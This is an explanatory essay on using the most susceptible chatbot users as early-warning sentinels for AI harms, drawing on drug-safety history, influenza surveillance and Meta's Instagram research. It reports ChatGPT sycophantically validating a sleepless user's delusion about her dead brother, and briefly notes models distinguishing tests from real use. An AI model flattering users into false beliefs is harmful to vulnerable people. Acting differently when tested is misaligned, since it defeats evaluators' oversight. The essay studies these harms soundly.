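# Using the Most Vulnerable Users as Early Warning Signals for AI Harms

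## What it means to watch the most vulnerable users first

The same behaviour by an AI product harms some people more easily than others. One way to catch such harm early might be to watch those people most closely and treat what happens to them as a warning for everyone else.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that may be a warning about the product or an isolated misfortune. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, had a 36-hour sleep deficit when she began asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The replies grew more encouraging over another sleepless night ("You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something"). Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

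Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. It often brings delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly even against clear evidence, such as Ms. A's belief about her brother. AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term is a description, not a clinical diagnosis, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out. The encouraging replies are an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy to a stage of training in which people score sample replies and developers adjust the model towards the high-scoring ones. Validating replies score well because people like hearing that they are right.

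Nobody can tell from Ms. A's case alone how much the chatbot contributed to her delusions. She took a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression, had barely slept and described a longstanding tendency towards magical thinking. Three months later, short of sleep again and back on the stimulant, she relapsed, although her account had by then switched automatically to GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues take the relapse as some support for coincidence, since the delusions came back largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. But they take the chat logs from before the first admission as evidence against coincidence, because the chatbot plainly helped the delusion to form in those conversations. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science for its *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely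 to be the sole cause. Even a perfect account of Ms. A's illness would not show whether other users are in danger, since that requires counting how many of them are affected.

### How medicine watches for harm

Drug regulators face much the same question when a doctor reports that a patient fell ill on a new medicine. They monitor medicines for harm after they go on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance, because trials are too small to find rare harms. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it. The median was 333 people for the 176 medicines against rare diseases and 1,787 for the other 322. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial programme of 1,787 people has about a five-in-six chance of containing no such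 case.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in *Pharmacovigilance* that trials also include only carefully chosen patients, whom doctors follow closely for a limited time, whereas people may take an approved medicine for much longer and alongside other drugs. EMA adds that some rare side effects show up only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people with varied health conditions have used a medicine.

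So regulators keep collecting reports. In the United States, patients and clinicians can report a suspected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through MedWatch, and manufacturers must by law submit the reports they hold, as the FDA explains in *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. An account of harm that a user, relative or clinician sends in voluntarily is called a spontaneous report. FDA staff search the reports for signals, which are evidence of a possible new harm strong enough to investigate but well short of proof of cause. Depending on what the staff find, the FDA may change the drug's label, write to doctors or, rarely, reconsider the approval.

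Sentinel surveillance closely monitors a small number of chosen places, whereas spontaneous reports can come from anywhere and regulators have to wait for them. Denmark has about 1,700 general practices, and in the 2022/23 season 147 of them served as sentinels for influenza and similar infections. *Primary care sentinel surveillance of influenza-like illness* (Botnen, Knudsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the doctors report every week how many patients they saw and how many had an influenza-like illness, and swab two volunteers for laboratory tests. Analysts compare the share of ill patients with a baseline from the five preceding seasons. That year the system detected an unusually early wave of respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections.

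The Danish practices became sentinels by signing up on a web page, not by being chosen for their frail patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) Regional Office for Africa's *Protocol for National Influenza Sentinel Surveillance* (2015) doesn't select for frailty either. It tells governments to look for clinics with a representative mix of patients, a known population, motivated staff and a road that supervisors can use. It advises against specialist hospitals because they see an unusual selection of the sick. The network's job is to supply the ordinary rates and trends against which health officials can judge an odd cluster of cases. It should not be the only source of early warning, and countries also need a more sensitive system to detect such clusters.

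Medicine also uses "sentinel" in another sense. *Sentinel Amenable Mortality* recounts that Rutstein and colleagues introduced the "sentinel health event" in 1976, with a list of illnesses, disabilities and early deaths that should not happen in a working health system. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1983) extended the idea to diseases that people get from their work. Even one event on such a list is a warning and reason enough to ask what went wrong. Mullan and Murthy (1991) credit this kind of case-by-case review, by a group of obstetricians, with a sharp fall in maternal deaths in New York City. The method doesn't require rates or a comparison group, but people must agree beforehand that such events are preventable. A psychotic episode in a sleepless person on stimulants is a doubtful candidate, since some such episodes would occur without a chatbot.

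A sentinel group is a group that observers watch closely because they expect changes in it to reveal a wider problem early or cheaply. Many sentinels, including the Danish practices, are chosen because they are easy to observe. Vulnerable users would be chosen because they are susceptible to harm, so the good record of influenza networks doesn't support choosing them.

### Susceptibility, exposure and the background rate

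Susceptible users are those more likely than others to be harmed by the same product behaviour, whether or not anyone can identify them in advance. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 patients, found by searching the records of an American medical centre, whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of them were in their first psychotic episode, so a watch list of people with known psychosis would have missed them. A broader list that included anyone with a history of psychiatric medication might have done better, because 25 of the 28 had such a history. However, the search could only find people in mental health care.

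Exposure is how much of the harmful behaviour a person encounters, measured for example by hours of use or the number of validating replies. It matters because the danger often builds up over a long dialogue without a single tipping point, as Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism in which the user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use both interact with the chatbot's sycophancy.

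In practice, sensitivity and exposure are hard to separate because both are often higher in the same people. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would make each validating reply more dangerous to them. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, and lonely people are prone to longer and more frequent chatbot sessions. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether Ms. A's case is a warning for other users. Anyone who spends as many hours with a chatbot may be at risk if the hours alone made her ill, but most users may never be if the stimulant and the magical thinking made her unusually sensitive.

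Some harm would have happened without the product, so the background rate has to be kept separate from the excess rate. The background rate is how often an outcome would occur in a group without the product, and the excess rate is how much the product adds. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them are susceptible to psychosis. Without the chatbot, 100 in every 10,000 susceptible people would develop psychosis in a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. With the chatbot, the figures are 110 and 2. The excess rate is therefore 10 per 10,000 among susceptible users and 1 per 10,000 among the others. The relative risk, which is the rate of harm in one group divided by the rate in another, is ten if we count only the cases the chatbot added. But the chatbot adds only 10 cases among susceptible users and 99 among the others, because the second group is so much larger.

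### Four claims that are easy to run together

Calling vulnerable users an early warning can mean that they are harmed earlier, more often, or more severely than other people, or that harm to them predicts harm to others. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that susceptible users are harmed earlier, a researcher needs to know how long after the release of a product or new version the harm began in each group. Report dates aren't enough, because someone already under a psychiatrist's care may have a delusion noticed sooner even if it didn't start sooner. Earlier detection might still be good enough for a monitoring programme. A higher rate of harm also doesn't guarantee an earlier first case. In the invented example, if the extra cases are spread evenly over the year, the odds are about ten to one that the first of them occurs outside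 the susceptible group, because that group is so small.

Showing that vulnerable users are harmed more often than others requires a count of the people harmed in each group, the size of each group, the background rate of harm to subtract, and some assurance that the groups had similar exposure. Case reports provide only the count. A hundred reports of chatbot users with bipolar disorder becoming manic could mean that chatbots are dangerous to them, or just that people with bipolar disorder sometimes become manic and many people now use chatbots.

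Severity compares how badly people were harmed, among those who were harmed at all. It covers whether they needed a hospital and for how long, whether they injured themselves, and whether they died. The group harmed most severely can differ from the group harmed most often. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa, people over 65 were less prone to infection than the young, yet the share of patients who died was highest among those over 50. Severe cases also attract more attention, which can make severe harm in a group look frequent.

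A sentinel group would be justified if harm to its members predicted later harm to other users, but this claim needs the most evidence. Researchers would need a record, over several products or model versions, of harm rising first among susceptible users and then among others. The record would also have to include cases where harm rose only among susceptible users, and cases where ordinary users were harmed without an earlier rise among susceptible ones.

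Peanut allergy shows how harm to the most vulnerable can fail to predict harm to others. Peanuts harm allergic people quickly, often and sometimes fatally, but these reactions don't show what peanuts do to anyone else. Warning labels are still worth having, and a chatbot that harmed only susceptible users would still need fixing. The Danish practices, by contrast, did not pick patients for being prone to influenza, and their cases are informative about the whole country because the same viruses circulate everywhere. Chatbot harm would be more like influenza than peanut allergy if sycophantic replies pushed most people's beliefs in the same direction as those of the most susceptible users, only less far. A rise in harm among the most susceptible would then be evidence about other users, but it wouldn't be if the replies had no effect on most people.

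### Why chatbots raise the question now

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A typical drug trial would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000, but at that scale such a harm reaches at least 70,000 people.

Testing before release does not reliably catch such harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. In mental health, according to Morrin and colleagues, most tests score a single reply or a scripted exchange of about five turns, while the conversations that end badly often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

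Chatbots also keep changing, whereas a medicine stays the same compound from year to year. Three months after her first admission, Ms. A's chatbot had automatically switched to a different model. Denmark can compare this winter's influenza with five earlier seasons, but a chatbot model may be replaced before anyone has collected a baseline for it, and what observers learn about one model may not hold for its successor.

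Clinicians who suspect that a chatbot has harmed a patient have no established equivalent of MedWatch for reporting it. Dohnány and colleagues point out that the rules for medical software do not cover general-purpose chatbots, because companies do not market them as medical products. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to build the missing system, to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians would file short reports of suspected episodes, patients would consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would ideally link both to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

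That will take time, and some decisions will have to be made sooner. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. If harm reliably appears first in susceptible chatbot users, watching them would shorten the wait for evidence.

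## When the most susceptible people are harmed first, and when they are not

Toxicologists often assume that a substance harms each person only above some threshold of exposure. If everyone's exposure rises together, the most susceptible people fall ill first because their thresholds are lowest, and others follow as exposure keeps rising. This is the simplest reason to expect that vulnerable users could give early warning of what an AI product will do to everyone.

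### The threshold model

Suppose a chatbot harms people who get too many validating replies in a week, and that the threshold is 50 replies for Ann, 200 for Ben and 1,000 for Cara. An update makes the chatbot more flattering, which raises the weekly count from 40 to 100 for all three and harms only Ann. If the next update raises the count to 300, Ben is harmed too. Someone monitoring Ann would have seen the risk to Ben one update earlier.

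*State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, on the risks of low doses of pollutants, explains that the rate of harm in a population can rise smoothly with exposure, even if each person has an abrupt threshold, because those thresholds vary. There may then be no exposure that is safe for everybody. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* similarly explains that a low dose of a chemical can affect some people while others would need a higher one.

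A person's threshold can also vary over time, a possibility included in the WHO definition that *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* quotes. Ms. A, who became deluded after sleepless nights on a stimulant, might have had the same conversation safely at another time. A list of susceptible users can therefore go out of date quickly.

In this model, harm to Ann can serve as an early warning for Ben only if three assumptions hold. First, the same mechanism must affect both of them, so that whatever harmed Ann would harm Ben at a higher exposure. Second, their exposure must be similar, because a robust person who talks to a chatbot for twelve hours a day can cross a high threshold before a fragile person who uses it for ten minutes crosses a low one. Third, somebody must notice that Ann is unwell and suspect the chatbot.

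Another problem is that the model describes individuals, while a monitoring programme watches groups. With equal exposure, the person with the lowest threshold is harmed first, more or less by definition. But nobody can observe a person's threshold directly, so a programme has to rely on something visible, such as a diagnosis or age, and the person with the lowest threshold may not have the diagnosis.

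In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them have a certain diagnosis. Each person has a threshold for harm, measured in hours of use a week. The thresholds follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 hours, centred on 35 hours for people with the diagnosis and 40 for everyone else. The lowest threshold in both groups will be near 16 hours, because the group without the diagnosis is 99 times as large and so contains more extreme people. The first person harmed is therefore about equally likely to come from either group, even though people with the diagnosis are more susceptible on average.

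### The odds of the first case

Thresholds are usually unknown, so researchers work with rates instead. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* treats the probability of harm at a given dose as a stand-in for physiological differences between people. If we knew those differences perfectly, we could predict which people would respond.

Let a group make up a share p of all users, and let its members suffer harm at r times the rate of everyone else, so that r is the relative risk. If there are N users and the others suffer harm at a rate of λ per person per year, the group produces pNrλ cases a year and everyone else produces (1 − p)Nλ. Provided that cases occur independently and at constant rates, the chance that the very first one comes from the group is the group's share of the total. N and λ cancel, which leaves:

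chance that the first case comes from the group = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If a group makes up 1% of users and its members have ten times the risk of everyone else, then pr is 0.1, 1 − p is 0.99, and the chance that the first person harmed belongs to the group is 0.1/1.09, or about 9%. It works like a raffle in which each member of the group holds ten tickets and everyone else holds one. There are 99 other people for each member, so the group holds 10 of every 109 tickets.

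| Relative risk (r) | Group is 0.1% of users | Group is 1% of users | Group is 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 50 | 5% | 34% | 85% |
| 99 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 500 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

A group that makes up 1% of users has an even chance of supplying the first case only at a relative risk of 99. For a group that is a fraction p of users, the break-even point is (1 − p)/p. A relative risk of 99 is very high. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 20, and a factor of 20 would give a 1% group only a 17% chance of supplying the first case. Even at a relative risk of 500, there is about one chance in six that the first case comes from outside the group.

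The group is still a good place for a small team to look, even when the first case is likely to occur outside it. Suppose a million people use a product, and each year it harms one in 10,000 members of the group and one in 100,000 other users. The first case among all users will occur after about a month on average, most likely outside the group. But no one can interview a million people. A team that can follow 10,000 will wait about a year for its first case if it follows the group, and about nine years if it picks users at random.

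The formula also uses constant rates, a simplification that can make its result too low or too high. If harm comes from exposure that accumulates over weeks, people with low thresholds reach them sooner, and the group's chance of being harmed first is higher than the formula gives. If the group's members avoid the product or use it less, r shrinks and so does that chance.

Medicines offer a check on all this, because researchers know in some detail how three notorious harms came to light.

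### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. The drug also eased morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Between 1957 and 1962 it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Many had phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot sits close to the trunk. As many as 40% of the badly affected babies died, and nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused.

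Thalidomide damages an embryo when the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilization. Exposure before or after that window is not thought to harm the embryo, and the drug does not malform adults' limbs at any dose. In the formula, the relative risk was therefore infinite, so the first case was certain to come from the susceptible group.

That certainty helped no one, because the embryo wasn't the patient and nobody was monitoring embryos. Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, and mice later proved less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys. The injury also stayed hidden until birth, about eight months after the dose that caused it, and many more women took the drug in those months.

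*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case of phocomelia after thalidomide exposure to 1956. Two clinicians, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause only in 1961. It left the British market that November and most others by 1962, and the epidemic of malformations ended. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits "alert practitioners" with spotting the defects promptly, but identifying the cause took five years, and 10,000 children were affected. Individual doctors were still able to find it because the injury was so rare and peculiar that a handful of cases was enough to prompt a search for a cause.

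Before that, adults taking thalidomide had reported a different injury. Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years and complained of tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities, unsteadiness and cramps. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking it. Such reports of nerve damage were one reason Frances Kelsey, the physician handling the application at the FDA, would not approve the drug. She also worried about its effects in pregnancy. American babies were therefore protected partly by the complaints of adults, the sturdier group, whereas a sentinel group is supposed to be the more vulnerable one, whose injuries warn everyone else.

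Doctors today prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma and for complications of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant. They can do this because the limb damage is confined to embryos. But the protection depends on how well these schemes work. In Brazil, some leprosy patients shared their pills with other people, and children were again born with limb damage.

### Abacavir

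Abacavir is an HIV drug. In the first six weeks, doctors diagnose a hypersensitivity reaction in 5% to 8% of patients, with some mixture of fever, rash, stomach trouble and breathing problems. The reaction worsens with each dose, and a patient who stops and then restarts the drug can die.

At first no one knew which patients were in danger from abacavir. In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to HLA-B\*5701, a variant of a gene that helps the immune system recognize foreign material. According to *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, abacavir probably attaches to the protein that the variant encodes and changes the shape of the groove in which the protein displays fragments to immune cells. People without the variant don't make the protein that the drug alters.

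The PREDICT-1 trial then tested whether doctors could use the variant to prevent the reaction. The trial, reported in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 1,956 patients in 19 countries, 5.6% of whom carried the variant. The researchers assigned half the patients to a blood test before treatment and kept carriers off abacavir. The other half got abacavir as usual and had their blood tested only afterwards. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was in which half. Because fever and rash have many causes, the researchers later put a patch containing abacavir on the skin of patients with a diagnosed reaction, to see whether their immune systems responded to the drug.

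The patch test confirmed reactions in 23 of 842 patients (2.7%) in the unscreened half and none of 802 in the screened half. Doctors' own diagnoses fell proportionally less, from 7.8% to 3.4%. The 3.4% is best read as a background rate, because in earlier blinded trials doctors had diagnosed the reaction in 2% to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir.

The first-case formula also applies to the unscreened half. Doctors diagnosed a reaction in 30 of the 49 carriers and in 36 of the 798 other patients, so carriers had about 14 times the risk. Carriers made up 5.8% of the patients, and the formula gives a 45% chance that the first diagnosed case would be a carrier, even though carrier status is one of the strongest genetic risk factors in medicine. The patch test confirmed reactions in 23 patients, all of them carriers, so the chance is 100% if only confirmed reactions are counted.

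So the answer depends on how well doctors can distinguish the harm from similar symptoms with other causes. Timing would not have distinguished them. In the screened half, where the patch test confirmed no reactions, a quarter of the patients with a diagnosis had symptoms within three days of starting the drug. In the unscreened half, it took five days for a quarter of the confirmed reactions to begin.

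False diagnoses hide a susceptible group more easily when the group is smaller. If one patient in 200 carried the variant and the risks stayed the same, carriers would account for only 6% of diagnosed cases, and the link might be missed. Something like this seems to have happened with Black people, who carry the variant much less often than white people. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes an early study, with only 78 Black participants, in which the variant did not predict their reactions. Mallal and colleagues attribute findings of this sort to false diagnoses, and point to a later American study in which every Black patient with a confirmed reaction was a carrier.

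Abacavir shows the value of studying susceptible people, but it offers little support for using them as sentinels for everyone else. The carriers' reactions did not predict harm to the other 94% of patients, who took the same dose and had no confirmed reactions. Even among the carriers, 19 of 49 tolerated the drug. The discovery did make it possible to protect carriers themselves. Mallal and colleagues calculate that testing 100 patients prevents about four diagnoses of a reaction and denies abacavir to two people who would have tolerated it. American care guidelines added the test in 2008.

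### Rofecoxib

Merck sold rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). It caused heart attacks and strokes, which are common among people who take arthritis pills even without rofecoxib.

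The earliest good evidence came from the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The medical journal CMAJ reported that the published article had left out three heart attacks among those on rofecoxib. Including them raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date.

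Of these drug cases, the VIGOR trial comes closest to a working sentinel group. Its patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which is itself a risk factor for heart disease, and they took 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. The harm appeared early in these susceptible, highly exposed people and was later found in others too. But people dismissed the warning at the time by assuming that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart and that rofecoxib was harmless. A comparison with a placebo would have ruled out that explanation.

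That comparison came four years later, by accident, from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. The trial excluded people with a recent heart attack or stroke. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. After adjusting for time in the trial, the risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times the risk on placebo. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

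It is hard to say whether heart patients were more susceptible to rofecoxib. In the APPROVe trial, the drug multiplied the risk by 9.59 in people with a history of artery disease and by 1.58 in the rest. But so few patients had such a history that the first figure could be anything from 1.36 to 416, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Moslemzadeh and colleagues, who analysed British medical records, found a statistically significant increase only in people with no history of cardiovascular disease. Heart patients certainly had more heart attacks, but that reflects their background rate and doesn't show how much risk the drug added.

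The delay before harm appeared also caused a dispute. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. The two groups had 22 and 20 events up to then, and 24 and 6 afterwards. Merck used this finding in court to argue that short courses were safe, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reported. The *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the article that year because of a statistical error. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's consultant concluded that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. There were too few events to establish that the harm began only after 18 months.

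Voluntary reports gave almost no early warning about rofecoxib. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the WHO's global collection of suspected drug reactions. The first report linking rofecoxib to a heart attack entered the collection at the end of 2003, more than four years after launch. The number of reports crossed the usual threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 reports eventually filed, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal, which patients and doctors had seen but had not connected with a painkiller.

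Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) note in *The Tell-Tale Heart* that a clinician in those years would have been very unlikely to link a heart attack to rofecoxib, and so to report it. Elderly arthritis patients also have heart attacks for other reasons, so a doctor could miss the link without being careless. The more prone a group is to an outcome for other reasons, the less any single case surprises a doctor, so the most vulnerable patients may generate the fewest reports per case. In the first-case formula, r for the first *noticed* case is the relative risk multiplied by the relative chance of recognition. If a 1% group has 50 times the risk but doctors recognize its cases only a fifth as often, its chance of supplying the first noticed case falls from 34% to 9%.

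Patadia and colleagues found that European health records showed a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks as early as the third quarter of 2000, about four years before voluntary reports did. They acknowledge that their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and that records take six months or a year to reach researchers. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use, and could detect the harm with two years of data.

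Brownstein and colleagues counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without needing to know which patients had taken rofecoxib, and found the rate 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale than before and after. The first unusual month came eight months after the launch, though the sustained rise began only in November 2000. National prescription figures can't establish that the extra patients were on rofecoxib, and a similar drug, celecoxib, was on sale at the same time. But the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

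### When susceptible people can warn others

Of these problems, the lack of a shared mechanism matters most, and there is a practical way to check for one. If susceptible and ordinary users differ only in their thresholds, ordinary users should show the same harm at higher exposure, or a milder form of it at the same exposure. Rofecoxib fits this pattern because people without heart disease also had extra heart attacks. Abacavir does not, since none of the 794 non-carriers who took a full dose had a confirmed reaction. For a chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be a small shift towards false beliefs among heavy users with no psychiatric history.

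Harm specific to one group calls for measures aimed at that group, such as blood tests before abacavir or regulators' warnings about antidepressants for young people. A monitoring programme that mistakes specific harm for general harm may needlessly restrict a product for everyone. The opposite mistake is worse, because a company that sees harm only among vulnerable users and calls it specific may be seeing just the people with the lowest thresholds for a general harm, as those who explained away the VIGOR results were.

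How quickly a harm must appear to be a useful warning depends on how fast the product spreads and changes. A reaction that appears within six weeks leaves time to protect later patients, but an injury that takes eight months to become visible leaves little. With chatbots, the model that caused the injury may have been replaced by then, and observers may blame its successor. Watching susceptible people gives an earlier warning only if their harm also becomes visible sooner than other people's. This happens when exposure has to build up to a threshold before it causes harm, but not when the delay is inherent in the injury, as it was with thalidomide.

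How easily a harm is noticed depends on its background rate and how distinctive it is. Psychosis, self-harm and suicide all occur without chatbots, especially among the people most likely to be on a watch list, so a monitoring programme that waits for relatives or doctors to make the connection risks missing it, as happened with rofecoxib and heart attacks. Chatbot harms can be easier to trace than those of painkillers because a delusion that grew in conversation may leave a transcript, while a heart attack caused by a pill looks like any other. A transcript like Ms. A's can make a single case suspicious in the way that phocomelia did.

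## What social media showed about uneven harm

Social media is a closer precedent for chatbots than any medicine is. Instagram tailors what it shows to each user, and its owner, Meta (called Facebook until October 2021), can change it overnight. The harms in dispute, such as sadness and dislike of one's own body, are also common among teenagers who don't use Instagram. The company also questioned teenagers who were already struggling, much as a sentinel programme would.

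### What Facebook asked teenage girls

The Wall Street Journal (2021) made public an internal Facebook slide from 2019 that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The number came from a survey of 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a web page that collects the slides.

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments, describes the method. Each user answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about problems in the past 30 days, whether or not these involved Instagram. Anyone who said yes got follow-up questions about one of those problems. So only girls who had already reported a body image problem rated Instagram's effect on it, and there were fewer than 150 of them. About a third said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better,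 and 45.5% said it made no difference.

Facebook objected to the way people read this. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, wrote that the figure applied only to girls with body image issues. On each of the other 11 issues on the slide, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said it made things better and 13% said it made them worse. Raychoudhury added that the research recorded opinions and could not show cause and effect.

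The company was right that "one in three" did not mean one in three of all girls. But the answers are still useful, because Facebook asked exactly the girls that a programme for watching susceptible users is meant to monitor. The small sample is a better reason for caution. Even if the 150 girls had been a perfectly random sample, the true share could plausibly be anything from 25% to 40%, and Facebook did not correct for who chose to answer.

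Facebook also surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, and held focus groups with 40 who were struggling. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this came to 16 respondents, or about 1% of everyone surveyed (it is nearer 0.6%). It also pointed out that the slide left out teenagers who traced none of their troubles to Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. The share of all users is the right measure of how common the problem is, but 0.6% of ten million teenagers would still be 60,000.

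Teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook commented that such teenagers might say the same about many things. This is a problem for any sentinel group chosen for its unhappiness, because when people feel bad about everything, their complaints about one product are weak evidence against it. Asking them about school and friends as well would help show whether Instagram stood out.

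### What Instagram showed the teenagers who felt worst

Meta's researchers later measured which posts teenagers saw, as well as asking for their opinions. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study from the 2023–24 school year. The researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. They counted posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, contained judgements about body types, or dealt with disordered eating.

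These body-related posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad had seen, and 3.3% of what the others had seen, according to 段智恆, who summarised the Reuters report for the Chinese-language news site cnyes. Posts with adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up another 27% of what the first group saw, nearly double the share for the others. Instagram's rules allowed the body-related posts. The researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation, and that some teenagers may have gone looking for this material.

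The teenagers who felt worst saw about three times as much of the content, whether Instagram's algorithm or the teenagers themselves chose it. The early warning in the threshold model depends on vulnerable users and other users having similar exposure. If the most susceptible people are also the most exposed, they may be harmed even sooner, but their harm is then weaker evidence about the risk to users who see a third as much.

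### What the courts decided in 2026

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

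The internal research became an issue in a federal trial in Oakland that month. Lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of concealing studies that showed Instagram is addictive to teenagers, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers*. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended the trial, so the accusation was not proven in court.

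The litigation doesn't help much in determining who was harmed first. A negligence verdict concerns one plaintiff, and companies settle for many reasons besides guilt. Thousands of lawsuits are pending, but like case reports, they don't show how common the harm is.

### What a small average can hide

The best estimate of the average effect comes from an experiment on American adults before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say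 over the analysis and the text.

Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment effectively compares Instagram with those apps.

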